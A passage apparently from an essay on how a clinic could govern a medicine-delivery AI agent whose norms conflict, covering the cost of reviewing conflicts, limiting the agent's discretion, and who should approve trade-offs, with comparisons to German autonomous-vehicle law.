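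The clinic had four norms and four varying facts, but Soteria's largest test policy had 41 formulas, which form 820 pairs. At five minutes per pair, reviewing them all would take about 68 hours. That review would still miss conflicts like the clinic's, where no two norms clash on their own. Reviewing all 10,660 groups of three at the same rate would take almost 900 hours.

The planner can filter out most of these groups because they never conflict, but each yes-or-no fact can also double the number of situations. Twenty such facts allow more than a million situations, and each needs its own planning query.

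The clinic can save work by replaying last year's deliveries through the planner and having the manager rule on the few dozen conflicts that would come up. This would still miss rare conflicts, which may be the most serious.

Germany allows driverless vehicles to operate only in defined areas that an authority has approved, so their developers and supervisors don't have to anticipate situations on every road in the country. The clinic could similarly let the agent relax norms only for routine medicines and refer all other conflicts to a person.

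### Who may approve a trade-off?

The manager might not be entitled to make all these rulings. The clinic's privacy officer may be responsible for N1, a doctor for N2, the finance department for N3 and a staff representative for N4. Requiring consent from whoever is responsible for each norm that a plan breaks would turn the conflict between the norms into a conflict between their owners. Every plan breaks at least one norm, so the privacy officer could veto Plan A, finance could veto Plan B and the doctor could veto Plan C.

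Lawmakers have faced similar questions. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, proposed deleting words from the German bill that left the approval of operating areas to the authority responsible under state law. Its comments on the bill are in the Bundestag's papers. The act now names an authority under federal or state law or, on federal trunk roads that the federation administers, a private-law company. For a single manoeuvre, the act assigns the decision to one supervisor, which avoids the problem.

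The clinic could likewise appoint one person to decide after hearing the others, within the legal limits on disclosing records. Until it does, the agent needs a default, and any default favours someone. If the agent waits whenever the owners disagree, the privacy officer and the finance department get the outcome they want every evening without having to persuade the doctor.
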